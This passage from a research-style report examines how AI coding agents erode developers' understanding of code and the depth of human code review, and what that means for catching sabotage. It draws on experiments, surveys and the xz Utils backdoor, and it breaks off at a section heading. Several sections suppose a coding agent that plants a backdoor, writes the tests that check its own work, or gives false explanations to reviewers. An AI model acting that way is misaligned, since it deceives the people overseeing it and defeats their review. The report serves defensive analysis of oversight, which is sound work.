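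Balepur and colleagues found that students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by typing the next prompt. Those who went file by file still scored lower than the average chatbot user. This is perhaps the most discouraging result for code review, because these students were doing roughly what a conscientious reviewer does.

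Asking for explanations did not help everyone either. The six students who asked the agent to explain the codebase averaged 64%, slightly less than those who pasted in the requirements. A request to explain a whole project may produce a general overview that people skim, whereas the engineers learning Trio asked about particular pieces of code they had just received. With only six students, the difference could also be due to chance.

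No researcher told some participants to check carefully and others not to, so nobody knows how much of the difference the habits caused. People who already program well may be more likely to check and may also find the code easier to understand. The students who accepted changes file by file had scored higher on a background test before they started, which fits that explanation. An experiment that assigned the habits at random could measure their effect. Some optimism is reasonable because a simple instruction to look for security problems had a large effect on reviewers in 2022.

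Developers can partly tell when they have lost understanding. In the mutation experiment, a participant who rated their comprehension one point higher on a five-point scale typically needed about 20% less time per mutation. But 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating to their own code and the chatbot's. The students who used an agent knew that they understood less and still preferred it because it was quick and easy. One said they rarely reviewed its changes, though they expected this to be "detrimental in the long run".

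### From mutations to sabotage

Together, the experiments give good evidence that people understand code less well when an AI writes it for them, at least right after it is written. The loss ranges from slight to large and seems to grow as the AI does a larger share of the work. It is harder to say how much this weakens the detection of sabotage.

Size is the most obvious difference from real software. In the mutation experiment, a participant could make up for much of what they hadn't learned while producing the program by rereading it in two or three minutes, which nobody can do with 200,000 lines. Three participants who noticed little or no difference between the programs said they would expect a difference in larger tasks.

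The assistants were also weak by late-2026 standards. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model they could run on their own equipment, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Given only the description of the grade calculator, it got the program wrong in all ten attempts. Participants therefore had to find and correct its mistakes, which probably taught them something about the code. A better model would give them less reason to examine the code. But it might also write clearer code that is closer to what they expect, and Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood shorter programs better. In the test-writing task, the strongest help went with the greatest loss, which suggests that better models will make matters worse, but this is only one task.

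All six experiments tested people within a session of at most a few hours, but real maintainers may have to judge a change months after they last saw the code. By then they will have forgotten much of what they wrote themselves, so the advantage of having written it could shrink. It could also grow, if people forget the exact text but remember the reasons behind it, as the original programmers in Naur's examples seem to have done. The experiments were too short to show which happens.

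The mutations differed from sabotage in several ways. The experimenter made them by simple rules and didn't try to hide them, and participants knew there were errors to find. Each error also broke something the program was supposed to do. If the code sets the cutoff for the top grade at 91 and the description gives it as 90, anyone who compares the two can see the error, and a test with a grade of exactly 90% would catch it. A backdoor that leaves the required functions intact creates no such mismatch.

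The 80% detection rate for mutations in chatbot code therefore doesn't indicate how much sabotage people would catch. The quiz results may be more useful, because spotting a backdoor depends on asking what a piece of code is for. The agent users did worse on questions about purpose, even with the snippet in front of them. If they are unsure what the legitimate code does, they are less likely to notice code that has no legitimate purpose.

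Asking the AI questions is one of the more promising ways for developers to understand code it wrote for them, but all these experiments used assistants that were trying to help. If an agent had planted a backdoor, its answers about the backdoor would be unreliable.

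## How software teams lose track of systems that AI writes and repairs

The experiments measured what one person knew about a program shortly after working on it. A company's software usually belongs to a team and may last for decades. A team can cope with large gaps in what each member knows if someone else fills them and people know whom to ask. But gaps that are harmless when a change is merged can add up over months of changes. The evidence on teams is mostly developers' reports about their own work, so it is weaker than the experimental evidence.

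### Debt in code, people and documents

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds intent debt to the ideas of technical debt in the code and cognitive debt in people's minds. Intent debt builds up in the documents when nobody writes down the goals, limits and reasons that should guide later changes.

Suppose an online shop deletes delivery addresses after 90 days because its lawyers promised this to a regulator. If the deletion code is tangled, the shop has technical debt. If nobody on the team knows how the deletion works, it has cognitive debt. If nobody recorded the promise, it has intent debt, and an agent asked to simplify the program might remove the deletion as pointless. A reviewer who had never heard of the promise would have no reason to object.

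Each kind of debt can make the others worse. New team members can't learn reasons that nobody recorded, people who don't understand the code make clumsy changes to it, and clumsy code is harder to understand. Storey expects AI to help with technical debt, since agents can tidy code and write tests, but thinks it may make the other two grow faster. If so, a company could see its software measurably improve while the other two debts grow, because the established tools measure technical debt.

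The student team that could no longer change its own product had both of the less visible debts, because its members had not written down the reasons for their decisions either. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt* reports that on one of Storey's student teams, a single student supervised the AI that generated the code, and the others could not. When someone requested a change, that student admitted being unable to make it because every attempt broke something else. The team seemed to have an expert, which may be worse than obviously lacking one, since people who think a colleague understands the code have less reason to check it themselves. However, these were students in a hurry, and the story comes from Storey, who did most to popularise the idea of cognitive debt.

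### What 76 accounts from practitioners can establish

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed what developers and their companies have written about the problem. They searched Google and sites such as LinkedIn, Medium and Reddit for phrases like "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding" together with terms for AI-assisted programming. They also followed up references, added articles they had saved, and used an AI model to search for more. Of 135 candidates, 92 were judged relevant, and 76 of those passed a quality check. Individual practitioners wrote 58 of the 76, and companies or vendors published 11. The rest were five preprints, an industry report and a technical document.

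For the quality check, the reviewers gave each source zero to two points on each of five criteria:

- whether it had an identifiable author with relevant expertise
- whether it explained the experience, data or reasoning behind its claims
- whether it separated evidence from opinion
- whether it appeared within the review period
- whether it aimed to inform readers and not to sell something

A source needed five points out of ten to qualify. This was a low threshold, because every remaining source presumably got two points for its date, the reviewers having already excluded anything published outside the period. A source written by a respected engineer to inform readers could score six without offering any evidence.

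The accounts describe developers who cannot explain code they merged themselves, and reviewers who confirm that the tests pass but no longer discuss why the code is written as it is. One contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Another describes work piling up on the few people who still know the security-sensitive parts. The account in the review that comes closest to sabotage describes developers who know too little about their system to work out how someone might attack it, which is called threat modelling.

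Tavantzis and colleagues are right not to report how many of their 76 sources mention each problem, because the counts wouldn't show how many teams have it. They searched for people writing about a loss of understanding, and a team that had adopted agents without trouble would have had little reason to write anything the search could find.

The sources aren't independent either. Publication peaked in March 2026, the month after Storey's blog post on cognitive debt, and many of the accounts respond to that post. The reviewers left out those that only restated it, but Storey co-authored the review, and two of the 76 sources are Storey's posts. The review is therefore best read as a catalogue of ways teams can lose track of their software.

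### How the gap opens

Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build coding agents, and surveyed another 80, for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (July 2026). Eighteen of the interviewees also used agents in their daily work. One had written no code by hand for six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. The interviewees have an interest in agents looking good, which makes their complaints more believable. Fifteen of them worked at large technology companies, so their experience may not match that of smaller firms.

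The first problem is the amount of code. One engineer said that a week's changes used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have started to give up reading them. To read 20,000 lines in a 40-hour week, a reviewer would have to get through 500 lines an hour and do nothing else.

Agents also leave duplicate and unused code behind. The same engineer found about 1,000 lines of code that appeared in two places, and a function that nothing used, because the old version was still there next to the new one. Asking what a piece of code is for works best as a way to detect sabotage when useless code is rare. In a program full of harmless leftovers, code with no apparent purpose doesn't stand out.

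Developers then merge code they don't understand because it works and they have deadlines. Some do so knowingly. One interviewee compared AI-generated code to a landmine that might go off, but saw no choice except to keep going. Lyu and colleagues reserve the term comprehension debt for understanding that people knowingly put off. Many of the accounts in the 76-source review instead describe a gap in understanding that nobody notices. Both can apply to the same code if the developer who merged it knows that they don't understand it, but their colleagues see the tests pass and assume that the developer does.

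The gap in understanding becomes apparent when someone has to change the code. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 Swedish undergraduates, who worked in teams of four to six on a mobile app over eight weeks. Some students accepted AI-generated code in one two-week stage of the project and got stuck when they had to modify it later. One then discovered that they had trouble with even the simplest syntax of the programming language. Another avoided the problem by rewriting the AI's code and making sure they understood it before using it. The diaries didn't count towards grades, so students had little reason to hide such failures. However, all the teams were free to use AI, so Ahmad couldn't compare them with teams that worked without it, and students also got stuck on copied code before AI tools existed.

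### When the AI also does the repairs

When a team got stuck, someone used to have to learn how the code worked, but now the team can hand the problem to an agent. An engineer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed described what happens when a bug appears: "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The agent analyses and fixes the bug, and the team runs regression tests to check that existing features still work. The team then moves on without understanding the program any better.

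If an online shop sometimes refunds a customer twice, a developer who fixes the bug by hand has to trace a refund from the customer's request to the bank transfer, and might notice a line that sends certain refunds to an account nobody recognises. A developer who gives the bug report to an AI agent sees the double refunds stop and the tests pass, but reads little or none of that code. If the agent also wrote the tests, it chose what they check.

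When developers repair a program by hand, they inspect its troublesome parts again, sometimes years after the original review. Handing repairs to AI removes this extra inspection. Nobody knows how much sabotage such inspections have caught, and the loss may be small, because a careful saboteur would probably avoid code that often breaks. But a developer tracing a bug has to follow what the program actually does, and is less likely than a hurried reviewer to accept a plausible description of it.

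Practitioners also have doubts about handing maintenance back to AI. In the survey by Lyu and colleagues, 53.9% rated it as effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices. That was still a majority, and agents are good enough at repairs that a team could keep a product running this way for a long time. Tavantzis and colleagues suspect a vicious circle in which people who have lost track of their system depend more on AI for decisions they cannot judge, and so lose track further. They say researchers have yet to investigate it.

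A more radical idea is to keep the specifications, tests and tools, and have AI rewrite the program from scratch when the team needs a new version. This did better in the survey, with 67.1% rating it effective. It would remove a backdoor that existed only in the old code, but it would not help if the agent that planted the backdoor also wrote the replacement. People would also have even less chance to become familiar with the program, because its code would keep changing.

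### Nobody understood the whole system before AI either

Large programs outgrew any one person's understanding long before AI wrote code. Goedecke writes in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that technology companies can have hundreds of millions of lines of code, and that a few resignations at the wrong time can leave a codebase with nobody who knows it. In a large enough codebase, everyone works with a partly wrong theory of the program. Goedecke has taken over abandoned codebases and learned to work on them effectively by following one operation end to end and then branching out with careful changes. This is good evidence against Naur's view that a dead program cannot be revived. The observation that nobody understands a whole system dates back at least to a 1994 book by the engineering professor Louis Bucciarelli, which Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system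 works* (2026) discusses.

Storey grants most of this. No single person has to understand everything, as long as the team shares enough understanding to change the system safely. How much is enough remains open, and Storey notes that some people think developers often don't need this understanding at all, since managers have always had to trust their teams. One of Lyu's interviewees made a similar comparison with compilers. Programmers once distrusted them and checked the machine code they produced, but most eventually stopped. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a compiler follows fixed rules to translate exact instructions, while an agent given a loosely worded request has to decide much of what the program will do.

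People didn't understand all of their software before AI, so complete understanding can't be what kept it safe. But this is weaker evidence that AI changes nothing. When a person writes code, at least one person has usually understood it at some point, even if that person later resigned. If an agent writes code and someone merges it unread, it may be that no one has ever understood it.

Goedecke's method also starts when an engineer takes over some code and has work to do on it, and a backdoor that leaves the program working creates no such work. "Enough understanding for the task" is a sensible standard, but a team finds out whether it meets the standard only if failure is visible. Developers who know too little to add a feature will discover this when they try, but they can go for years without learning that they couldn't recognise a backdoor.

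Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray (2026) conclude that agents will carry the engineering knowledge while people carry the organisational knowledge, such as what the business needs and which rules it must follow. Their paper, *Skills for the future software profession*, summarises two roundtables, held in Singapore in January 2026 and in New York in June, each with roughly 30 to 40 participants from universities and companies. The interviews by Lyu and colleagues provide some support for this conclusion. One engineer pointed out that the reason for a piece of code may exist only in a developer's head, where an agent cannot look it up.

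Organisational knowledge is useful for catching sabotage. To notice that the wrong people can read patients' records, someone has to know who is supposed to read them and check the code against that rule. A hospital administrator may know that only the doctors treating a patient should open the patient's record. But if only agents understand the program, the administrator has to trust an agent's report or rely on tests, which a program with a backdoor can pass.

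Roychoudhury and colleagues expect people to remain liable for code that agents write. Liability gives people a reason to be careful, but it doesn't enable them to judge code they can't understand. The roundtable participants saw developers accepting AI-generated code with little scrutiny, and the roundtable's summary concludes that manual review has become an unreliable safeguard.

### Smaller changes and recorded reasons

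In the original blog post, Storey suggested that teams could require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. To make that feasible, practitioners in the 76-source review recommend small changes, and one of them never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. This advice fits the records from Chromium OS, where reviewers were more likely to miss security flaws in changes that touched many directories.

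Splitting code into smaller changes doesn't reduce the amount to review, however. If a week's 20,000 lines arrive as 100 changes of 200 lines each, someone still has to read them all. A reviewer who sees one piece at a time may also miss what the pieces do together. Small changes help only if the team also produces less code, which is hard to ask of a company that bought agents for their speed.

Storey reports that some readers saw cognitive debt as a failure of ordinary engineering discipline that clear specifications, rigorous reviews and thorough tests should prevent. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI has changed the incentives, because code now takes so little effort to produce that even disciplined teams have to hold themselves back.

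A team can reduce the burden on reviewers by being strict only where harm would be serious. One account in the review lists login systems, payments, data deletion and changes to the structure of databases. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Amazon did something similar during a 90-day "code safety reset", requiring two-person review and documented approval for changes to around 335 critical systems. An attacker could still reach a critical system through a less closely guarded program that it depends on.

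Recording the reasons for decisions takes comparatively little effort and deals directly with intent debt. Storey advises recording them when the team makes the decision, because they can be impossible to recover later. Written reasons give future reviewers something to compare a change with. If the shop had recorded its promise to the regulator, a reviewer could see at once that the deletion code must stay. But documents can't replace understanding, as group B's mistakes in Naur's compiler story showed.

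A practitioner in the review warns that an AI may invent a confident-sounding reason when it doesn't know the real one. If the AI had planted a backdoor, its false reason would become part of the record that later reviewers rely on.

### Having to explain code before merging it

Some practitioners in the review propose a stricter remedy, in which the coding agent quizzes developers about AI-generated code and blocks them from merging it until they can explain it.

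Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, increasingly require contributors to understand the AI-assisted code they submit. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies on AI-assisted contributions and found that 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, for example by asking contributors to understand, test and explain what they submit. One project, however, tells contributors that they need not fully understand every line. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) found that all 34 of the projects it classed as regulating AI use without banning it gave the contributor's understanding as a reason for their rules. Many projects have no rules, though. Hora and colleagues found policies in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular repositories on the hosting site GitHub.

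Such rules are hard to enforce. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that the project Ghostty turns away contributors who can't explain their changes without AI tools. But maintainers usually deal with contributors in writing, and Robles and German point out that AI can also write the description of a change, the tests and the replies to a reviewer's questions. These are no longer good evidence that a person understands the code. A company can enforce the rule more easily, because a colleague can ask the author in person.

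There is some experimental evidence that having to explain code helps. Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*, gave 78 novices up to 90 minutes to build a web application for course registration. One third worked without AI, one third used it freely, and one third used it but had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before adding it. A second AI model graded these explanations from one to five and accepted scores of three or higher. Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass, usually because they had restated the code without saying why it worked.

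Sankaranarayanan then turned off the AI and inserted a fault into everyone's program. When a user added a course, it appeared to be saved but vanished when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault.

| | By hand | AI, no explanation needed | AI, explanation required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to build | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

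The requirement added about 16 minutes and nearly tripled the success rate among those who used AI. The difference between the two AI groups is too large to attribute to chance. But the explanations may have prepared people for this particular fault. They answered a standard prompt about how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the program's internal record of, for example, which courses a student has chosen, and the fault was in that part of the code. The experiment doesn't show whether explaining the code would help as much with a fault elsewhere. Sankaranarayanan also concedes that being made to slow down may have helped, separately from the explaining.

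Professional developers might be less willing than the novices to put up with having to explain their code. Even among the novices who had to do so, 72% found the requirement annoying or an obstacle at first. Someone under deadline pressure could paste in an explanation from another AI, which would defeat the purpose.

The main worry about using AI to restore understanding is that a team will seem to understand code that it doesn't. Storey warns that this happens when AI writes the explanations as well as the code, and that it makes the debt harder to detect. A practitioner in the 76-source review accepts generated explanations as a starting point, but not as a substitute for the team "deciding what it believes". AI explanations can still be useful. In the group that used AI freely, the six people who repaired the fault had asked the AI for explanations an average of 4.2 times, compared with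 0.4 times for those who failed. They may have been more capable or more curious, but the engineers in Anthropic's experiment who questioned the AI about its code also did well. People probably learn much less from reading an explanation they didn't ask for, delivered with a finished change.

Even a sincere explanation in the developer's own words could miss a backdoor. The participants in this experiment knew that something was wrong and what it looked like, whereas a backdoor's victims know neither. A developer can correctly explain how a login page checks passwords without mentioning an extra comparison further down. A requirement meant to catch sabotage would have to make developers state the purpose of each part of a change and identify any part they can't explain. It would work better against sabotage by an agent than by a person, because a developer who had planted the backdoor would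 know what to leave out.

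## Who reviews code changes submitted by AI agents

A rule that developers must explain AI-generated code helps only if somebody reviews that code. GitHub publicly records who commented on each pull request in open-source projects, so researchers can count how often a person visibly took part in the review.

### Agents' and people's changes in the same projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents had no recorded review. The pull requests came from AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests labelled by whether an agent or a person wrote each one. Its agents include Claude, Codex, Devin and Copilot. The researchers kept only projects that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, a rough sign of popularity.

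Projects that use agents heavily may review all changes less, so comparing this figure with one for human-authored changes in other projects could mislead. Duma and colleagues therefore also compared 9,616 changes by agents with 5,574 by people in the same projects. AIDev's creators had chosen the human-authored changes to resemble the agents', and Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 that turned out to be written by AI.

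| Who left a recorded review | Agents' changes, all projects | Agents' changes, shared projects | People's changes, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI agents | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Only people | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| At least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person had written them. But they reviewed without any AI reviewer almost three times as often when the author was a person.

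The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The figures also don't separate merged changes from rejected or abandoned ones, so they don't show that 61% of agents' code entered the software unread.

### Comments that instruct the agent

Duma and colleagues then used text-matching rules to sort people's comments. A comment counted as steering if it named an AI tool and told it to do something, such as fix a formatting error. If it triggered some other automatic tool, for instance to rerun the tests, it counted as automation. Everything else counted as human review. The researchers checked 800 comments by hand and found that the rules had sorted 96.5% of them correctly.

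In the shared projects, steering made up 26% of human comments on agents' changes, but only 2% on people's changes. People took part equally often in reviewing both, but when they did, an agent's change received about 1.4 human-review comments on average, compared with 2.4 for a person's change (calculated from the paper's totals).

Even those averages overstate how much evaluation took place, because "Thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me") counted as human review. The researchers tried to separate such remarks from real criticism, but the people sorting the comments disagreed too often about which were which.

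Steering can also involve careful reading. A maintainer has to know how a limit on password guesses works before telling an agent to fix it because it doesn't cover administrators. Telling the agent to fix a failing test only requires having seen the test report, but the rules put both comments in the same category.

### Why an approval is weak evidence of understanding

Suppose an agent submits a change to the way an online shop issues refunds. One test fails, the maintainer tells the agent to fix it, the tests pass, and the maintainer approves the change. The maintainer may not have read any of the code, but the record looks like a healthy review because it contains a human comment, a revision in response and an approval.

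The record can also make a reviewed change look unreviewed. A maintainer might study the refund code for an hour, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment. Duma and colleagues acknowledge that they would count this change as unreviewed, because it looks the same in the record as one that nobody opened.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for human-authored changes was 21.5%. A developer who sets an agent to work doesn't write the code, so they are in one sense an independent reader, but they asked for the change and presumably want it merged. Agents' changes receive independent review more often than people's if these developers count as reviewers, and less often if they count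 as authors.

Whether developers' reviews of their own agents' code protect against sabotage depends on who the saboteur is. A developer has no reason to protect a backdoor the agent planted, but may rely on the agent's account of what it did. If the developer is the saboteur, their approval is no evidence that the code is safe.

Agarwal and colleagues also followed projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to 14%, the steady rate for human-authored changes. AIDev was first described in 2025, so the high unreviewed share in its records may partly reflect an early period when people were trying agents out. However, another team, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that individual reviewers approved more of the agents' changes and commented less as time went on. These findings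 could both be true if more changes now get a reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

### How reviewers choose what to read

Comments don't show why a reviewer opened one change and ignored another. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 people in 31 countries with code review experience about this. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

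Few of the reviewers surveyed rejected AI-written code on principle, but only 19% said they used the same criteria for starting a review regardless of the author. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 67% wanted the automated tests to pass, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. The most common reason for postponing a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% selected. About half postponed reviewing very large changes that the author hadn't divided into parts, and about half postponed reviewing changes that altered the program's behaviour without adding tests.

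Because AI can also write a fluent description, respondents looked for signs that are harder to fake. For newcomers, 82% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first feedback, 81% to evidence of proper testing, and only 23% to an active GitHub profile. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output and would not return, 56% would ask the newcomer, before reviewing the change, to show that they understood it.

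These filters are good at keeping out careless work but do much less against a dishonest contributor, who can keep a harmful change small, test it thoroughly and answer every comment politely. A capable agent could do the same. The filters might still help indirectly if reviewers use the time saved to read the remaining changes more carefully.

### What reviewers say they need before approving

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to compare the standards respondents said they applied to human-authored and AI-authored changes. Because both papers draw on the same respondents, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Sixty-five per cent initially trusted an AI-authored change less than a human-authored one.

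Respondents also accepted different evidence as sufficient for AI-authored code. For human-authored code, 41% most often approved once tests covered the risky behaviour, and 29% once they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves. For AI-authored code, 24% relied on tests and 55% on their own reasoning. Respondents also said they would give running AI-authored code higher priority and spend a smaller share of their time working out its purpose from the description. If part of a change was probably fine but they had no time to verify it, 44% would block an AI-authored change until someone resolved the question, compared with 19% for a human-authored change.

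If reviewers behave like this, it helps with detecting sabotage, since tests are weak against backdoors. But reasoning through the critical cases means thinking about situations the program is supposed to handle, such as a wrong password or a locked account on a login page. Those cases don't include an extra, secret password, so the reviewer also has to read the code for things that shouldn't be there.

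Rahman and colleagues asked how willing people were to accept various code changes without further explanation, provided the tests passed. The gap between human-written and AI-written changes was largest for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. For refactoring, 52% were willing when a person had written the code and 20% when an AI had. This extra caution is sensible because it is hard to check a claim that behaviour has not changed. Few people were willing to accept changes to security-sensitive code, whether written by a person (8%) or an AI (5%).

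Actual reviews are probably less strict than respondents reported. Respondents always answered the refactoring question about human-authored code before the one about AI-authored code, which encouraged them to report a difference. The second question also referred specifically to additional human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship. People also describe their own reviewing generously. In the 2022 survey of reviewers, most said they always considered security, though few had mentioned it unprompted.

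An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues discuss, provides similar evidence. The researchers showed 385 developers a proposed code revision, labelled as written by either a person or an AI, and asked whether they would accept it. The label had no statistically supported effect, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions. A single revision in an experiment is much simpler than a pull request in a project the reviewer is responsible for, so this result doesn't refute the survey. It still suggests that distrusting AI in general may not make someone review a particular piece of code more carefully.

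### Who bears the cost

A change that an agent produces in minutes can take a person an hour to check. Rahman and colleagues use "reviewability debt" to mean the work left to the reviewer when a pull request looks finished but its purpose, testing or future maintainer is unclear. One respondent objected to work that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Among all respondents, 78% said that the number of pull requests needing review had risen since AI-authored ones became common in their projects, and 58% described the rise as moderate or significant.

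Reviewers pass some of this burden on to contributors. In 57% of the usable written answers about unequal effort, respondents said that reviewers gave more time and explanation to contributors who had visibly made an effort. Some reviewers had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output, and sent a short checklist instead. That's fair to the reviewer, but an honest beginner whom they mistake for a careless AI user loses the teaching that a review used to provide.

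Some projects have stopped accepting outside contributions altogether. Steve Ruiz, founder of the digital whiteboard company Tldraw, noticed contributors who ignored clear instructions or did all the work and then disappeared before signing the final form. According to The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), Ruiz concluded that they were probably AI bots and closed the project to outside contributions in January 2026. This protects the maintainers' time and removes one route for a hostile change, but it also excludes outsiders who might have spotted a problem.

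Survey respondents mostly wanted narrower rules, such as a cap on how many AI-authored pull requests one person may have open, or a requirement that someone responsible for login and permissions code approve any AI-authored change to it. Under the second rule, someone who knows the program would review the code where a backdoor would do the most damage, though this still depends on the reviewer having enough time.

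### Review volume inside companies

The best-known example of a review backlog comes from a New York Times report by Mike Isaac and Erin Griffith, which The Star republished in April 2026. After a financial services company began using Cursor, an AI coding tool, its monthly output rose from 25,000 lines of code to 250,000, and one million lines were soon waiting for review. If the company reviewed 25,000 lines a month, it would need more than three years to clear them, even if nobody wrote anything new.

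The report does not name the company, and the figures come from Joni Klippert, who runs StackHawk, a security start-up that was working with the company. StackHawk has a commercial interest in companies worrying about unreviewed code. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the work of reviewing them, since agents can add long stretches of repetitive code that a reviewer gets through quickly. The case shows how bad a backlog can get, but it is weak evidence about the typical company.

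*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), analyzes records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It compares changes at firms that adopted AI tools early with changes over the same period at firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. However, the number of tasks that firms finished and put into use showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out a rise larger than 12%.

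Chen and Stratton attribute the difference to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. At these firms, then, the average review doesn't seem to have turned into a formality. Reviewers resisted, and the company paid in delays. Some of the extra comments may have come from AI reviewers, though, and a manager who sees 30% more code and hardly any more finished work has an obvious reason to push for faster approvals. (The economists have since extended their data to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.)

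### How shallow review could weaken later review

If reviewers do give way, the damage may outlast the busy period. Agarwal and colleagues propose a feedback loop with the following steps:

1. Agents produce more code, so each reviewer has more to read.
2. Reviewers skim. A developer with two hours a day for reviews can give five changes 24 minutes each, but fifteen changes only eight minutes each. Long stretches of reviewing also wear people out, and code that looks polished makes them less wary.
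3. Skimming gives them little practice in finding subtle faults and leaves them without a good mental model of the program. They also write less code themselves, and get less useful criticism of the code they do write.
4. They come to the next review less able to judge it, and miss more even when they try.

A team could fall into this loop just by reviewing code too fast, even if it never hands repairs to an agent. Comprehension debt would build up in the people everyone else relies on to understand the code.

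Agarwal and colleagues built this theory from opinions and present it as a proposal for others to test. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit discussions and drew a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. An AI model labelled the passages, and the researchers then decided by hand which factors mattered and how they were connected, arriving at 26 factors and 67 links. Early adopters and companies with something to sell are overrepresented in such material, and an AI may have written some of it. People also repeat plausible worries that they have never seen come true, so the large sample supports the theory less than it seems to.

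Some of these links have better support than others. Chen and Stratton's results are evidence against the idea that more code always makes review shallower, at least so far and at the firms they studied. In experiments, developers who actively checked AI-written code also understood it better, which fits the link from shallow reading to poor understanding, although researchers did not assign those habits at random. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with junior engineers supports the claim that people who rely on AI while learning get less practice at debugging.

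The evidence from the Chromium OS records is mixed on the last step. Familiarity with a file from earlier reviews was associated with better detection, as the theory would predict, but general reviewing experience was associated with worse detection. Practice in general may therefore matter less than familiarity with the particular program, and the loop is more believable if reviewers lose that familiarity than if their reviewing skill declines overall.

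The theory also doesn't imply that the decline is inevitable. The same practitioners say that reviewers read AI-written code more closely when they distrust it or when their employers hold them responsible for what they approve. AI tools may help a reviewer understand a change, but practitioners disagree about whether leaving the whole review to AI improves or harms security. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the team's expertise and how it organises its reviews.

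A company could check whether its code reviews are getting worse by inserting harmless mutations into a random sample of pull requests, recording how many the reviewers catch, and removing the rest before release. If the detection rate fell over a year while the number of approvals held steady, that would be a clear warning of a decline that could not be seen in the approval records. A steady detection rate would be only mildly reassuring, because mutations are cruder than sabotage.

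## The xz Utils backdoor and the tampered Claude Code extension

Two real incidents are better evidence of how people discover backdoors than mutations are. In 2024, someone used a trusted position on the project to hide a backdoor in xz Utils, an open-source compression package that most Linux systems include. In October 2026, someone tampered with copies of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while the copies were being delivered to users. People discovered both backdoors before either did much known damage, but not by reviewing a proposed change.

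### How a newcomer came to share control of xz

xz Utils shrinks files and restores them. Its core is liblzma, a library that other programs use so that their authors don't have to write their own compression code. Few Linux users have heard of it, but a great deal of software depends on it, often through some other library.

Lasse Collin had maintained xz for more than a decade, mostly alone. In late 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes to the public mailing list. The following spring, people with no history on the project complained there that Collin was too slow to accept changes, and pressed for another maintainer. Collin replied that health problems had limited what he could do, that xz was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. By early 2023 Jia Tan could merge changes without anyone's approval, and in March they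 published their first release.

The people who complained left almost no trace anywhere else, so many investigators suspect that they were the attacker under other names. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Jia Tan did more than two years of competent work before adding the backdoor, and would easily have passed the checks that reviewers now say they apply to newcomers.

According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), the two backdoored releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, appeared in late February and on 9 March 2024. The malicious code interfered with how a server checks logins over SSH, the usual way to control a Linux machine remotely. Part of the code was disguised as test data, and part was present only in the release files.

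Collin was the only person who understood a widely used library well. He was overstretched, so he had good reason to welcome help, and he had nobody to consult about a newcomer. None of this had to do with AI. On a larger team, several people might have looked at Jia Tan's work and discussed it. Once Jia Tan, the attacker, had learned the program, Collin was the only other person who understood it well.

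AI could make such projects safer or more fragile. A maintainer with a good agent might not need a stranger's help with routine work. But maintainers also have more contributions to review, and AI agents have begun to submit malicious changes.

### A login that took half a second too long

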